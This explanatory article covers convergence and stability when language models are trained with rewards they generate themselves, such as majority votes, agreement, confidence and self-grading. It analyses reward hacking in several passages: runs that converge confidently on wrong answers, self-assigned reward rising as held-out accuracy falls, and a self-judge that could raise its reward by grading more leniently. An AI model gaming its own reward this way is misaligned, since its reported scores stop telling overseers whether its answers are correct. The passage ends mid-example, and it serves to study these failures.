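# Stability and non-stationarity in language models trained on their own generated rewards

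## How can a language model produce its own training reward?

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by having it answer problems, scoring the answers, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score, or reward, usually comes from outside the model. Verifiable rewards, for example, come from a program that compares a mathematical answer with a reference answer, runs code against tests, or checks a formal proof. Researchers also train models on self-generated rewards, which they compute from the model's own outputs or probabilities without an external correct answer. The model may grade its own responses, or the reward may depend on whether a response matches the most common answer among several responses to the same problem, or on how much probability the model gave to the text it produced.

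Each update changes the model, which generates both the answers it will train on next and the reward that scores them. Training is non-stationary when its data or target changes over time, and here both can change at once. Researchers who study the stability of such training examine whether it settles, where it settles, and whether the model has improved by then.

The main motive is that labels are expensive, since every new problem with a verifiable reward needs an answer or a test that somebody wrote. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) adds that reliable answers become hard to obtain as models reach expert level in specialised fields. Similarly, *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) argues that human feedback may carry too little information to improve a model that already performs about as well as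 its supervisors. Creative writing and open-ended questions have no answer key, so the usual practice is to fit a separate reward model to human preferences and freeze it. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) argues that a frozen reward model cannot improve along with the model it trains.

He and colleagues trace confidence rewards to two earlier methods for training classifiers: entropy minimisation (Grandvalet and Bengio, 2004) and pseudo-labelling (Lee, 2013), which uses a classifier's own confident predictions as its labels. In 2022, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on its own reasoning, keeping only the reasoning that led to its majority answer. In 2024, Yuan and colleagues had the model judge its own outputs. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) then used the majority vote as a reward for reinforcement learning.

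### Reinforcement learning in brief

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $\theta$ the model's parameters. The policy is the model treated as this distribution over responses. A rollout is one complete response sampled from the policy during training, typically reasoning followed by a final answer.

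Training tries to raise the average reward $J$. The policy gradient gives the direction in which to move the parameters:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

The term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ points towards parameters that make the response more probable. It is multiplied by the advantage $A$, so the update makes the response more likely if $A$ is positive and less likely if it is negative, and a larger advantage gives a larger update. In its simplest form, the advantage is the reward minus the average reward for the same prompt, $A_i=r_i-\bar r$. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) shows that subtracting a baseline that depends only on the prompt leaves the gradient correct on average and can make its estimate much less noisy.

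Earlier methods trained a second network, about as large as the policy, to predict that baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does without it. GRPO samples a group of $G$ rollouts for one prompt and scores each against the others:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token of a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. GRPO also clips the update, which limits the incentive to move a token's probability far at once. When all the rewards in a group are equal, whether the answers are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt adds nothing to the reward part of the update.

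Many set-ups add a KL penalty, a cost on moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning:

$$J_\beta=\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta\,\Vert\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes it. *DeepSeekMath* used $\beta=0.04$ with 64 rollouts per question. Some later recipes, including those of the OLMo 3 and Magistral models, drop the term. That is a modest change when the reward is verifiable, but when the model generates its own reward, the reference policy may have been the only fixed part of the objective.

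### The training loop

Whatever the reward, training runs through the same steps.

1. Sample a batch of prompts and, for each prompt, a group of rollouts from the current policy.
2. Score each rollout and turn the scores into advantages.
3. Update the parameters along the policy gradient.
4. Go back to the first step with the updated policy.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) used 256 prompts and 16 rollouts per prompt at each step. Zuo and colleagues sampled 64 rollouts per prompt for the vote, then trained on 32 of them to save computation.

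A language model can produce its own training reward by scoring its own outputs, so each update to the model can also change how it scores. Training doesn't change the scorer when the reward is verifiable. A proof checker, for example, applies the same rules at step 1,000 as at step 1. In another variant of self-generated reward, the model also writes the problems, with one copy proposing tasks and another solving them, so the prompts change during training too.

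### The kinds of self-generated reward

A judge reward comes from prompting the model to grade its own response. If the model produces $M$ grades $s_1,\dots,s_M$ for the same response, the reward is their average:

$$r_{\mathrm{judge}}(x,y)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}s_m,\qquad s_m\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\text{grading instructions},x,y)$$

Yuan and colleagues had the model grade each response three times on a scale from 0 to 5, then averaged the grades. This kind of reward suits advice, essays and other responses that contain no short final answer to compare.

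A majority reward does need such an answer. Let $a_i$ be the final answer of rollout $i$ and $\hat a$ the most frequent final answer in the group. Then

$$r_i=\mathbf{1}[a_i=\hat a]$$

which is 1 for a rollout that sides with the majority and 0 for any other. The formula is the ordinary answer-key reward with $\hat a$ in place of the reference answer. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) sets the two side by side and notes that the majority version reinforces agreement whether or not the agreed answer is correct.

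An agreement reward replaces the all-or-nothing vote with a share, namely the fraction of the other rollouts that give the same final answer:

$$r_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{1}[a_j=a_i]$$

EMPO, a closely related method, clusters responses by meaning and rewards each one with the fraction of responses in the group, including itself, that fall in its cluster. An agreement reward gives more common minority answers a higher reward than rarer ones, whereas a majority reward gives all minority answers zero.

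Confidence rewards look at token probabilities and need no comparison between rollouts. As *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) sets out, the common versions average some measure of confidence over the positions of a response and differ in the measure. Write $p_t$ for the distribution over the next token at position $t$, $T$ for the number of tokens, and $U$ for the uniform distribution over the vocabulary. The three usual choices are

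$$r_{\text{log-prob}}=\frac1T\sum_{t}\log p_t(y_t),\qquad r_{\text{entropy}}=-\frac1T\sum_{t}H(p_t),\qquad r_{\text{self-cert}}=\frac1T\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}(U\,\Vert\,p_t)$$

where $H(p)=-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Take a toy vocabulary of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The log-probability is −0.105 if the model produces the first token and −2.303 if it produces the second. The entropy reward is −0.325 and the self-certainty 0.511 in either case, because those two depend on the whole distribution and ignore which token came up. With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 the entropy reward drops to −0.693 and self-certainty to zero.

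All these rewards depend on the measured quantity being correlated with correctness. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn against treating a response's likelihood or entropy as a probability of correctness without further calibration. A model can be confident in a wrong answer, and its rollouts can share a mistake.

### One prompt, eight rollouts

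Suppose the policy produces eight rollouts for an arithmetic problem whose true answer is 15. Five end in 12 and three in 15. The table gives the rewards and mean-centred advantages, $r_i-\bar r$.

| | Each of the five answering 12 | Each of the three answering 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority reward | 1 | 0 |
| Advantage | +0.375 | −0.625 |
| Agreement reward | 0.571 | 0.286 |
| Advantage | +0.107 | −0.179 |
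| Answer-key reward | 0 | 1 |
| Advantage | −0.375 | +0.625 |

The average majority reward is 5/8, or 0.625, so the rollouts ending in 12 score 0.375 above average and those ending in 15 score 0.625 below it. Scoring with the answer key gives the same differences with opposite signs, so on this prompt the majority reward pushes the policy away from the correct answer as strongly as the answer key would push it towards that answer. If 12 had been correct, both rewards would have produced the same update.

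The agreement reward gives the same signs as the majority reward, but smaller magnitudes. GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes that difference, so both self-generated rewards become +0.775 and −1.291, because the group contains only two distinct answers. With a third answer in the group, the two rewards would differ again. The majority reward would also no longer be an exact mirror image of the answer key, since the majority reward and the answer key would both penalize a stray 9.

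The wrong vote could have two causes, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*: a bias in the policy's most probable answer, and chance variation in a small group of rollouts. If the policy gave 12 a probability of 0.45 and 15 a probability of 0.55, 12 would still win an outright majority in about 26% of groups of eight. Larger groups reduce these chance errors but don't correct a policy that favours 12, and Wang, Wang and colleagues point out that such a bias is generally undetectable without outside supervision.

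A real update also sums over many prompts that share the same parameters, which makes the effect in the example much weaker. In small models from the Qwen3 and Llama families, Wilson and colleagues found that with batches of 64 to 128 prompts, a prompt's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in that prompt's output. For the 76 prompts in one training batch whose majority answer was wrong, they estimated that the majority-vote update would still raise the expected answer-key reward on 82%. The gradients from wrong votes pointed in unrelated directions and largely cancelled, while those from correct votes added up. Errors that follow a shared rule do not cancel. When the researchers corrupted about 20% of correct labels at random, the expected update kept its direction, but when they corrupted the same share according to response length, its direction changed greatly.

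The cancellation has limits. Wilson and colleagues took a majority vote over 64 answers to each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Before training, the vote was right on 74.7% of the problems. After 20 training steps, it was right on 77.2% for the model trained on majority rewards and 84.5% for the model trained with the answer key.

### Stability, convergence, policy collapse and reward hacking

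Papers on this subject do not always distinguish stability from convergence. A run is stable when its reward, entropy, response length and accuracy change gradually from one update to the next. It converges when the policy approaches a limit, so that further updates barely change it. Neither term implies that the model's answers are correct.

To see why, suppose training in the eight-rollout example continues until all eight rollouts answer 12. Every majority reward is then 1 and every advantage is 0, so this prompt no longer changes the policy. On this prompt, the run has converged to a wrong answer, quite possibly by a smooth and stable path. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states more generally that, for a single prompt, a majority reward drives the probability of the policy's most likely answer to 1, which results in reward hacking if that answer is false.

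Reward hacking occurs when the training reward rises while the quality it is meant to measure stays flat or falls. It does not require intent, because training reinforces any output that scores well. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports this in a long training run with majority-vote rewards, where the self-assigned reward and the divergence from the original model jumped together as accuracy on held-out tests fell.

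In policy collapse, the policy concentrates on a few outputs, in the extreme case one answer for every prompt, while accuracy falls. A model that answers 12 to this problem and gives sensible answers elsewhere has hacked its reward on one prompt without collapsing in this sense. Some papers use the term more broadly. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a policy collapses when it narrows onto its initial majority answer, which may be correct.

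The training reward alone does not distinguish these cases, because eight rollouts that agree on 12 earn the same full score as eight that agree on 15. He et al. therefore also track reward accuracy, which is how often the self-generated reward matches the reward a correct answer key would give. In the example, reward accuracy is zero out of eight. Computing it requires the answer key that the method was meant to work without.

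## What shifts each time the model is updated?

When a model generates its own rewards, updating it can change both the responses it trains on next and the scores those responses receive. Starting with settings where one or both of these changes are absent helps separate them.

### What stays fixed in four kinds of training

In supervised learning, the model fits a dataset of inputs and target outputs collected beforehand. Training changes only the parameters, not the dataset, so it minimises the same loss function throughout.

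In reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward, the model trains on its own outputs instead of a fixed dataset, so a model that has learned to write longer proofs then trains on longer proofs. The checker and the objective stay the same. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* defines the objective as the pass rate, which is the policy's average accuracy over the prompts.

A reward model that is fitted to human preferences and then frozen gives a particular response the same score throughout training. However, it learned from responses that an earlier policy generated, and its scores become less reliable as the current policy's responses become less similar to those.

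When a model is trained on rewards it generates itself, each update can change both the responses it samples and the scores those responses receive. For example, if the reward is based on the majority answer, the same response ending in 15 can earn 1 at step 10 and 0 at step 100 because the majority answer has changed.

| Setting | Responses used for training | Source of the score | Score of a given response |
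|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Fixed dataset | Fixed target outputs | Depends only on the model's fit |
| Verifiable reward | Sampled from the current policy | Fixed checker | Constant |
| Frozen reward model | Sampled from the current policy | Fixed network | Constant, but less reliable for unfamiliar responses |
| Self-generated reward | Sampled from the current policy | The current policy | Can change at every update |

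Some methods fall between the last two rows. In *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained chemistry models on tasks such as translating a molecule into a description. A copy of the same model was then given the description, and the reward was the likelihood it assigned to the original molecule. They kept the copy fixed during each phase of training to "stabilize the reward landscape", and started the next phase from the improved model.

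### Over-optimisation of a frozen reward model

Training can go wrong even when the scoring function is fixed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a policy trains for a long time against an imperfect reward model. Human labels were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the "gold" reward instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers fitted smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to those labels. The policy then trained on the proxy's score alone.

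The proxy reward kept rising. The gold reward rose at first and later fell. Gao and colleagues expressed it as a function of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one:

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The fitted constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. With the natural logarithm, the curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$, and training against the proxy past that point lowers the gold reward. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. A KL penalty made the gold reward level off earlier but did not raise it at a given divergence, so the penalty acted much like stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues warn that the KL penalty result may be sensitive to their settings.

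More preference data helps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

Increasing the number of comparisons from 30,000 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 11%. The formula also implies that the permitted divergence, which limits how far to train, should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. A smaller divergence wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

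Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attribute the decline to a shift in distribution. A reward model of limited flexibility cannot match human preferences on every response, and the usual procedure fits it to responses from the initial policy. After the first update, the policy writes somewhat different responses, and other reward parameters would generally fit these better. Even unlimited data from the initial policy would not correct this mismatch. Ackermann and colleagues therefore refit the reward model at intervals, giving more weight to old comparisons whose responses the current policy is likely to produce. This needs no new labels, and it improved the final policy on summarisation and chatbot tasks.

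A frozen scorer can also stop being informative. In *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model graded writing and role-play against written criteria. As training went on, the scores bunched in a narrow, high range, which leaves group-relative methods such as GRPO little difference between responses to learn from. A separate agent then revised the scoring system every five steps, and a revision was accepted only if it fixed a diagnosed fault on recent rollouts and left sound scores intact. Policies trained this way scored higher than policies trained with fixed criteria. Changing the reward can therefore help when the changes respond to evidence of error, but a self-generated reward changes as a by-product of each update, with no such test.

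### The gradient term that training leaves out

The usual form of the policy gradient assumes that the reward does not depend on the model's parameters, an assumption that self-generated rewards violate. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) states that the policy gradient identity holds when the reward has "no explicit dependence on θ".

For a single prompt, write the reward as $r_\theta(y)$, with a subscript to mark the dependence. The average reward is

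$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r_\theta(y)]=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,r_\theta(y)$$

Both factors in the sum now depend on $\theta$, so the product rule gives two terms. The log-derivative trick, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses to derive the ordinary policy gradient, replaces $\nabla\pi_\theta$ with $\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. The result is

$$\nabla J=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[r_\theta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\right]}_{\text{kept}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla r_\theta(y)\right]}_{\text{dropped}}$$

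When a model generates its own rewards, the gradient of the expected reward has two terms. The first makes high-scoring responses more likely, and the second would change the parameters so that the same responses score higher. Standard training code drops the second term because it computes each reward as a plain number and does not differentiate through it. Each training step therefore treats the reward as fixed, and the next step recomputes it from the new parameters.

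Whether the omission matters depends on the reward.

**Log-probability.** Let the reward be the log-probability of the whole response, $r_\theta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y)$. The dropped term is then

$$\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)\,\frac{\nabla\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}=\nabla\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)=\nabla 1=0$$

because probabilities always sum to 1. Nothing is lost, and training climbs the true gradient of $J$, which here is minus the entropy of the response distribution. The common version of this reward divides by the response length $T$, and then the dropped term is $\nabla\mathbb{E}[1/T]$. It is zero only if the update leaves the average of $1/T$ unchanged, and otherwise it would favour shorter responses.

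**Agreement.** Let $p_a$ be the probability that a rollout ends in answer $a$. The expected share of other rollouts that agree with it is also $p_a$, so the reward for answer $a$ is $p_a$ and the average reward is $\sum_a p_a^2$. The kept and dropped terms are both equal to $\sum_a p_a\nabla p_a$. Dropping one of them halves the gradient without turning it:

$$\sum_a p_a\nabla p_a=\nabla\Big(\tfrac12\sum_a p_a^2\Big)$$

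Training performs gradient ascent on half the sum of the squared answer probabilities. This function of the policy stays the same across updates, and it is largest when one answer has all the probability.

Both cases follow a general rule. If the reward for an output depends only on that output's own probability, say as $f(p)$, then the kept term is the gradient of $\sum F(p)$, where $F$ is an integral of $f$. The objective therefore remains the same function of the model's probabilities, even though the reward for each output changes as the model is updated.

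**Judge.** A judge reward does not follow this rule, because the grade for one response can depend on any part of the model. If $s$ is the grade that the model gives, the dropped term contains

$$\nabla r_\theta(y)=\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[s\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(s\mid\text{grading instructions},x,y)\right]$$

When a model is trained to maximise the grades it gives its own writing, the full gradient of the expected grade includes a policy gradient term for the grading, which would train the model to give higher grades. Leaving this term out removes a direct incentive towards leniency. The grades can still change, because the model writes and grades with the same parameters, and an update to its writing may make its grading stricter, more lenient or different in some other way.

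There may then be no fixed objective at all. Suppose a model writes essays in three styles, A, B and C, and its grades happen to depend on its current habits as follows:

$$r_A=p_C-p_B,\qquad r_B=p_A-p_C,\qquad r_C=p_B-p_A$$

When A is common, B earns a high grade and becomes common. This raises the grade of C, and as C becomes common, the grade of A rises. With very small natural-gradient steps, a kind of update explained below, the policy cycles through the three styles indefinitely while its average reward stays at exactly zero. No function of the policy can keep increasing around a closed loop, so this training does not steadily increase any fixed objective. The judge is artificial, but the definition of a judge reward allows it.

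### A reward that reinforces itself

The agreement reward changes as the model is updated, but training still moves in a consistent direction. Suppose a policy gives three answers to a problem with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Each answer's expected agreement reward equals its probability, so the average reward is $0.5^2+0.3^2+0.2^2=0.38$. Subtracting this average from each reward gives advantages of +0.12, −0.08 and −0.18.

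A natural-gradient step measures the size of an update by how much it changes the probabilities, where an ordinary step measures the change in the parameters. As *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* sets out, for a policy that stores one adjustable score per answer, such a step adds each answer's advantage to its score. This multiplies each probability by the exponential of the advantage and rescales the results to sum to 1. With a step of size 1:

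| | Top answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability and reward before the step | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Advantage | +0.12 | −0.08 | −0.18 |
| Probability × exp(advantage) | 0.564 | 0.277 | 0.167 |
| Probability and reward after the step | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.17 |

The reward for the top answer has risen from 0.50 to 0.56, although its correctness has not changed. Its advantage has grown from 0.12 to about 0.14, so the next update reinforces that answer more strongly.

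After five such steps the probabilities are about 0.91, 0.06 and 0.03. If the rewards had stayed at their starting values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the top answer would have reached only 0.76. The policy moves toward the same answer in both cases because the initial rewards already favour it, but recomputing the reward speeds this up.

The average reward rises from 0.38 to 0.83. Accuracy on this problem climbs from 50% to 91% if the top answer is correct but falls from 30% to 6% if the second answer is correct, even though the rewards at every step are the same in both cases. Moving probability towards responses the model already prefers is called sharpening, and theorems about it describe where such runs end.

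An ordinary gradient step on the same three scores also multiplies each advantage by the answer's probability. The step is smaller, moving the probabilities only to about 0.52, 0.29 and 0.19, but it moves each answer in the same direction as before. In a full language model, updates from other prompts can add to this movement or oppose it.

### Stable points and optimal points

Researchers had earlier found the same kind of feedback in models whose predictions change what they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper uses $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ for that model's loss on a data point $z$.

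A model is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that it induces:

$$\theta_S\in\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_S)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when every model faces the data that it would itself induce:

$$\theta_O\in\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A model is stable if no alternative would do better on the data that the model itself produces. To be optimal, it must do at least as well as every alternative when each is evaluated on the data it would produce. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that checking stability therefore takes one model and its own data, whereas checking optimality means comparing every possible model on the data it would produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: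 Past and Future*, compare stable points to echo chambers because the data at a stable point never contradict the model.

A coin-flip example from Perdomo and colleagues shows how a stable model can differ from an optimal one. Suppose a feature $x$ is either +1 or −1, and a model predicts heads with probability $\tfrac12+\theta x$. The prediction affects the coin, which lands heads with probability $\tfrac12+0.2x+0.2\theta x$. The stable value is $\theta=0.25$, where the predicted probability equals the true one and the expected squared error is 0.1875. The optimal value is $\theta=0.33$, with an error of 0.183. At this value the model overstates the coin's bias, but doing so increases the bias and makes the outcome easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call lowering the loss this way steering, as opposed to learning.

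Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, extended the definitions to policies whose rewards depend on the policy itself, which is the closest match to self-generated rewards. Standard training targets stability because each step treats the current reward as fixed. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises earlier algorithms for solving an ordinary problem with the reward fixed and then recomputing the reward, since they can settle on a policy that earns less than the best available. Holding the reward fixed drops the gradient term that measures how changes to the policy affect the reward.

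Optimality here concerns only the reward that the model assigns itself, so a policy that earns more reward is not necessarily better. Under the agreement reward, a policy that splits evenly between two answers is stable because each answer earns 0.5 and any third answer earns 0, so no other policy can average more than 0.5 against those rewards. It is not optimal, because a policy that always gives one answer earns 1. Every such one-answer policy is both stable and optimal, even if its answer is wrong. With a judge reward, the model could steer toward higher reward by grading more generously.

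### When repeated retraining converges

The simplest response to performative feedback is to retrain on the latest data, deploy the new model and repeat:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

Perdomo and colleagues proved that this converges under a condition on three quantities. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data distribution moves when the parameters move by one unit. The smoothness $L$ limits how quickly the gradient of the loss changes with the data and the parameters. The strong convexity $\gamma$ is the least curvature of the loss, so a larger $\gamma$ means a more sharply defined minimum. If

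$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{L}$$

then retraining converges to a single stable point $\theta_S$, and the distance to it shrinks at least by the factor $\varepsilon L/\gamma$ in each round:

$$\lVert\theta_k-\theta_S\rVert\le\left(\frac{\varepsilon L}{\gamma}\right)^{k}\lVert\theta_0-\theta_S\rVert$$

If each round halves the distance to the stable point, ten rounds reduce it to less than a thousandth of its initial value. Curvature keeps each new solution near the old one, and the condition ensures that this effect outweighs the shift in the data. Under similar assumptions, stable points also lie close to optimal ones. A related theorem, with a stricter limit on sensitivity, covers taking a single gradient step per round, which is closer to how reinforcement learning works.

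Retraining can fail to converge if any one of the assumptions is dropped. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the loss is smooth but linear in $\theta$, so it has no curvature. Retraining then makes $\theta$ alternate between 1 and −1 forever, even though the data respond only slightly to the model. In another of their examples, the data change abruptly when $\theta$ crosses one half, and no stable point exists.

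This theorem applies poorly to language models trained on their own rewards, first because it assumes strong convexity. The loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters. Even if training could adjust the response probabilities directly, expected reward is linear in them, as in the counterexample, so it is not strongly convex. A KL penalty adds curvature in the probabilities, though not in the parameters, and several recent training recipes omit it.

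The assumption of low sensitivity is also doubtful. When two answers are nearly tied and the group of rollouts is large, a small change in the policy can flip the majority and swap the two answers' rewards. The theorem's conclusion that there is a single stable point also fails, at least for agreement rewards. With three possible answers, each of the three policies that always give the same answer is stable. The assumption that a given model always induces the same data does hold while the prompts are fixed, because a given policy then always produces the same distribution of responses and rewards. It no longer holds when the model chooses its own problems based on its earlier history.

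Mandal and colleagues restored convergence in their setting by adding a penalty on squared probabilities that is large relative to the sensitivity of the rewards. Applied to the agreement reward, this has an awkward effect. If each round maximises $\sum_a q_a p_a-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_a q_a^2$ over new probabilities $q$, with the current $p$ held fixed, then as long as no probability reaches zero the solution for $n$ possible answers is

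$$q_a=\frac1n+\frac1\lambda\left(p_a-\frac1n\right)$$

With the penalty weight $\lambda$ set to 2, the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become about 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26 after one round, and later rounds bring all three to one third, as they would for any $\lambda$ above 1. The penalty guarantees convergence by removing all of the policy's preferences, including the correct ones.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that retraining can have a better outcome when what the model predicts depends partly on its own predictions and partly on a signal it does not influence. For example, whether people watch a video may depend both on its quality and on whether the platform promoted it because it expected people to watch. With suitable regularisation, retraining converges to the direction of the independent signal, even when the effect of the model's predictions is many times stronger.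 Without that signal, retraining converges to zero. An agreement reward on a single prompt has no such signal, because the correct answer does not appear in its formula and affects training only through the model's initial probabilities.

Hardt applies the argument to language models that repeatedly fit a mixture of real text and their own output. Any constant share of real text, however small, eventually brings the model to the real distribution, given unlimited samples. With no real text, the model stays where it is. Similarly, fitting the three-answer policy to its own unweighted samples would leave it at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on average, but weighting those samples by the agreement reward moves it towards its top answer.

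## Where does training on self-generated rewards converge?

On a single prompt, training on an agreement or majority reward tends to converge on the answer the model already gives most often, whether or not it is correct. Several theorems formalize this under different assumptions about the reward, the size of each update and the KL penalty. These assumptions determine how fast the model approaches certainty in that answer and whether it gets there.

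### Sharpening

Self-training cannot create information that a model lacks, but Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that it can help because recognising a good response is often easier than producing one. A model can directly compute the probability of any response it is given, but finding its most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case. Training can do some of this searching in advance, so that the model then produces its highest-scoring responses directly.

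Huang and colleagues use the term sharpening for any process that tilts a model towards responses with a higher self-reward. They mostly study the simplest such reward, the log-probability of a response under the starting model $\pi_0$. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ that keeps the policy near $\pi_0$, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

With $\beta=1$ this squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. Three responses with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 move to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the probability of the top response approaches 1.

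Huang and colleagues compute the reward once, from the starting model. If the model instead recomputes the reward after each round and measures the KL penalty from its latest policy, each round raises the response probabilities to a power above 1 and renormalizes them, so the exponents multiply across rounds. With $\beta=1$, the probability of the top response can rise from 0.50 to 0.66, 0.87 and 0.98 in three rounds. The ranking of the responses stays the same throughout.

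To say when a model counts as sharpened, let $y^*(x)$ be the starting model's most probable response to prompt $x$. A model $\hat\pi$ is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-sharpened if

$$\Pr_x\left[\hat\pi(y^*(x)\mid x)\ge 1-\delta\right]\ge 1-\epsilon$$

That is, it gives the top response a probability of at least $1-\delta$ on all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of prompts. A $\delta$ below one half is enough in practice, because greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each position, is certain to find a response that has more than half the probability.

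The cost of sharpening depends on how often the starting model produces its own top response. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient:

$$C_{\text{cov}}=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

If the top response has probability 0.01 on every prompt, the coefficient $C_{\text{cov}}$ is 100. For the hardest classes of model, any method that only samples responses and reads their probabilities provably needs samples in proportion to $C_{\text{cov}}/\epsilon^2$, apart from logarithmic factors. Sampling many responses per prompt and fine-tuning on the most probable one comes close to this minimum.

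The coefficient grows quickly with response length. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a total probability of about 0.00003, which gives a coefficient of about 38,000. Huang and colleagues therefore also prove versions of the result in which the model only has to reach responses whose log-probability is near the maximum, and these versions require much less coverage.

The most probable response may not contain the most probable answer. Suppose one derivation ending in 12 has probability 0.05, while 100 different derivations ending in 15 have probability 0.004 each. A log-probability reward sharpens the model towards the derivation of 12, while a majority reward sharpens it towards 15, because the derivations of 15 have a combined probability of 0.40.

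Huang and colleagues tested whether sharpening helps by sampling up to 50 responses per question and keeping the one with the highest log-probability. This beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task they tried, and it beat greedy decoding for at least one model on every dataset. They also found that correct responses tended to have higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones. That comparison pools different questions, so part of the difference may arise because easy questions produce responses that are both likelier and more often correct. The first experiment avoids this problem because it chooses among responses to the same question.

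In some cases accuracy fell as the number of samples grew, sometimes because the model was too weak for its probabilities to be informative, and sometimes because selection favoured short responses, which are more probable but leave out useful reasoning. Fine-tuning Phi-3.5-mini on the selected responses raised its accuracy relative to greedy decoding by about 19% on MATH, a set of competition problems, but by only 2% on the easier school problems of GSM8K. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they are somewhat optimistic.

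### A convergence theorem for the majority reward

He and colleagues proved that training on a majority reward converges to the model's first majority answer. Their analysis starts from an idealised round of training that maximises the expected reward minus a KL penalty, measured from the policy at the start of that round. Responses with the majority answer earn 1 and all others earn 0. The best policy therefore multiplies the probability of every majority response by $e^{1/\beta}$ and rescales. If $p_k$ is the total probability of the majority answer after $k$ rounds, then

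$$p_{k+1}=\frac{p_k\,e^{1/\beta}}{p_k\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p_k}$$

Equivalently, each round multiplies the odds $p/(1-p)$ by $e^{1/\beta}$. Suppose the majority answer is wrong and has probability 0.40, the correct answer has 0.30, and other answers share the remaining 0.30. With $\beta=1$:

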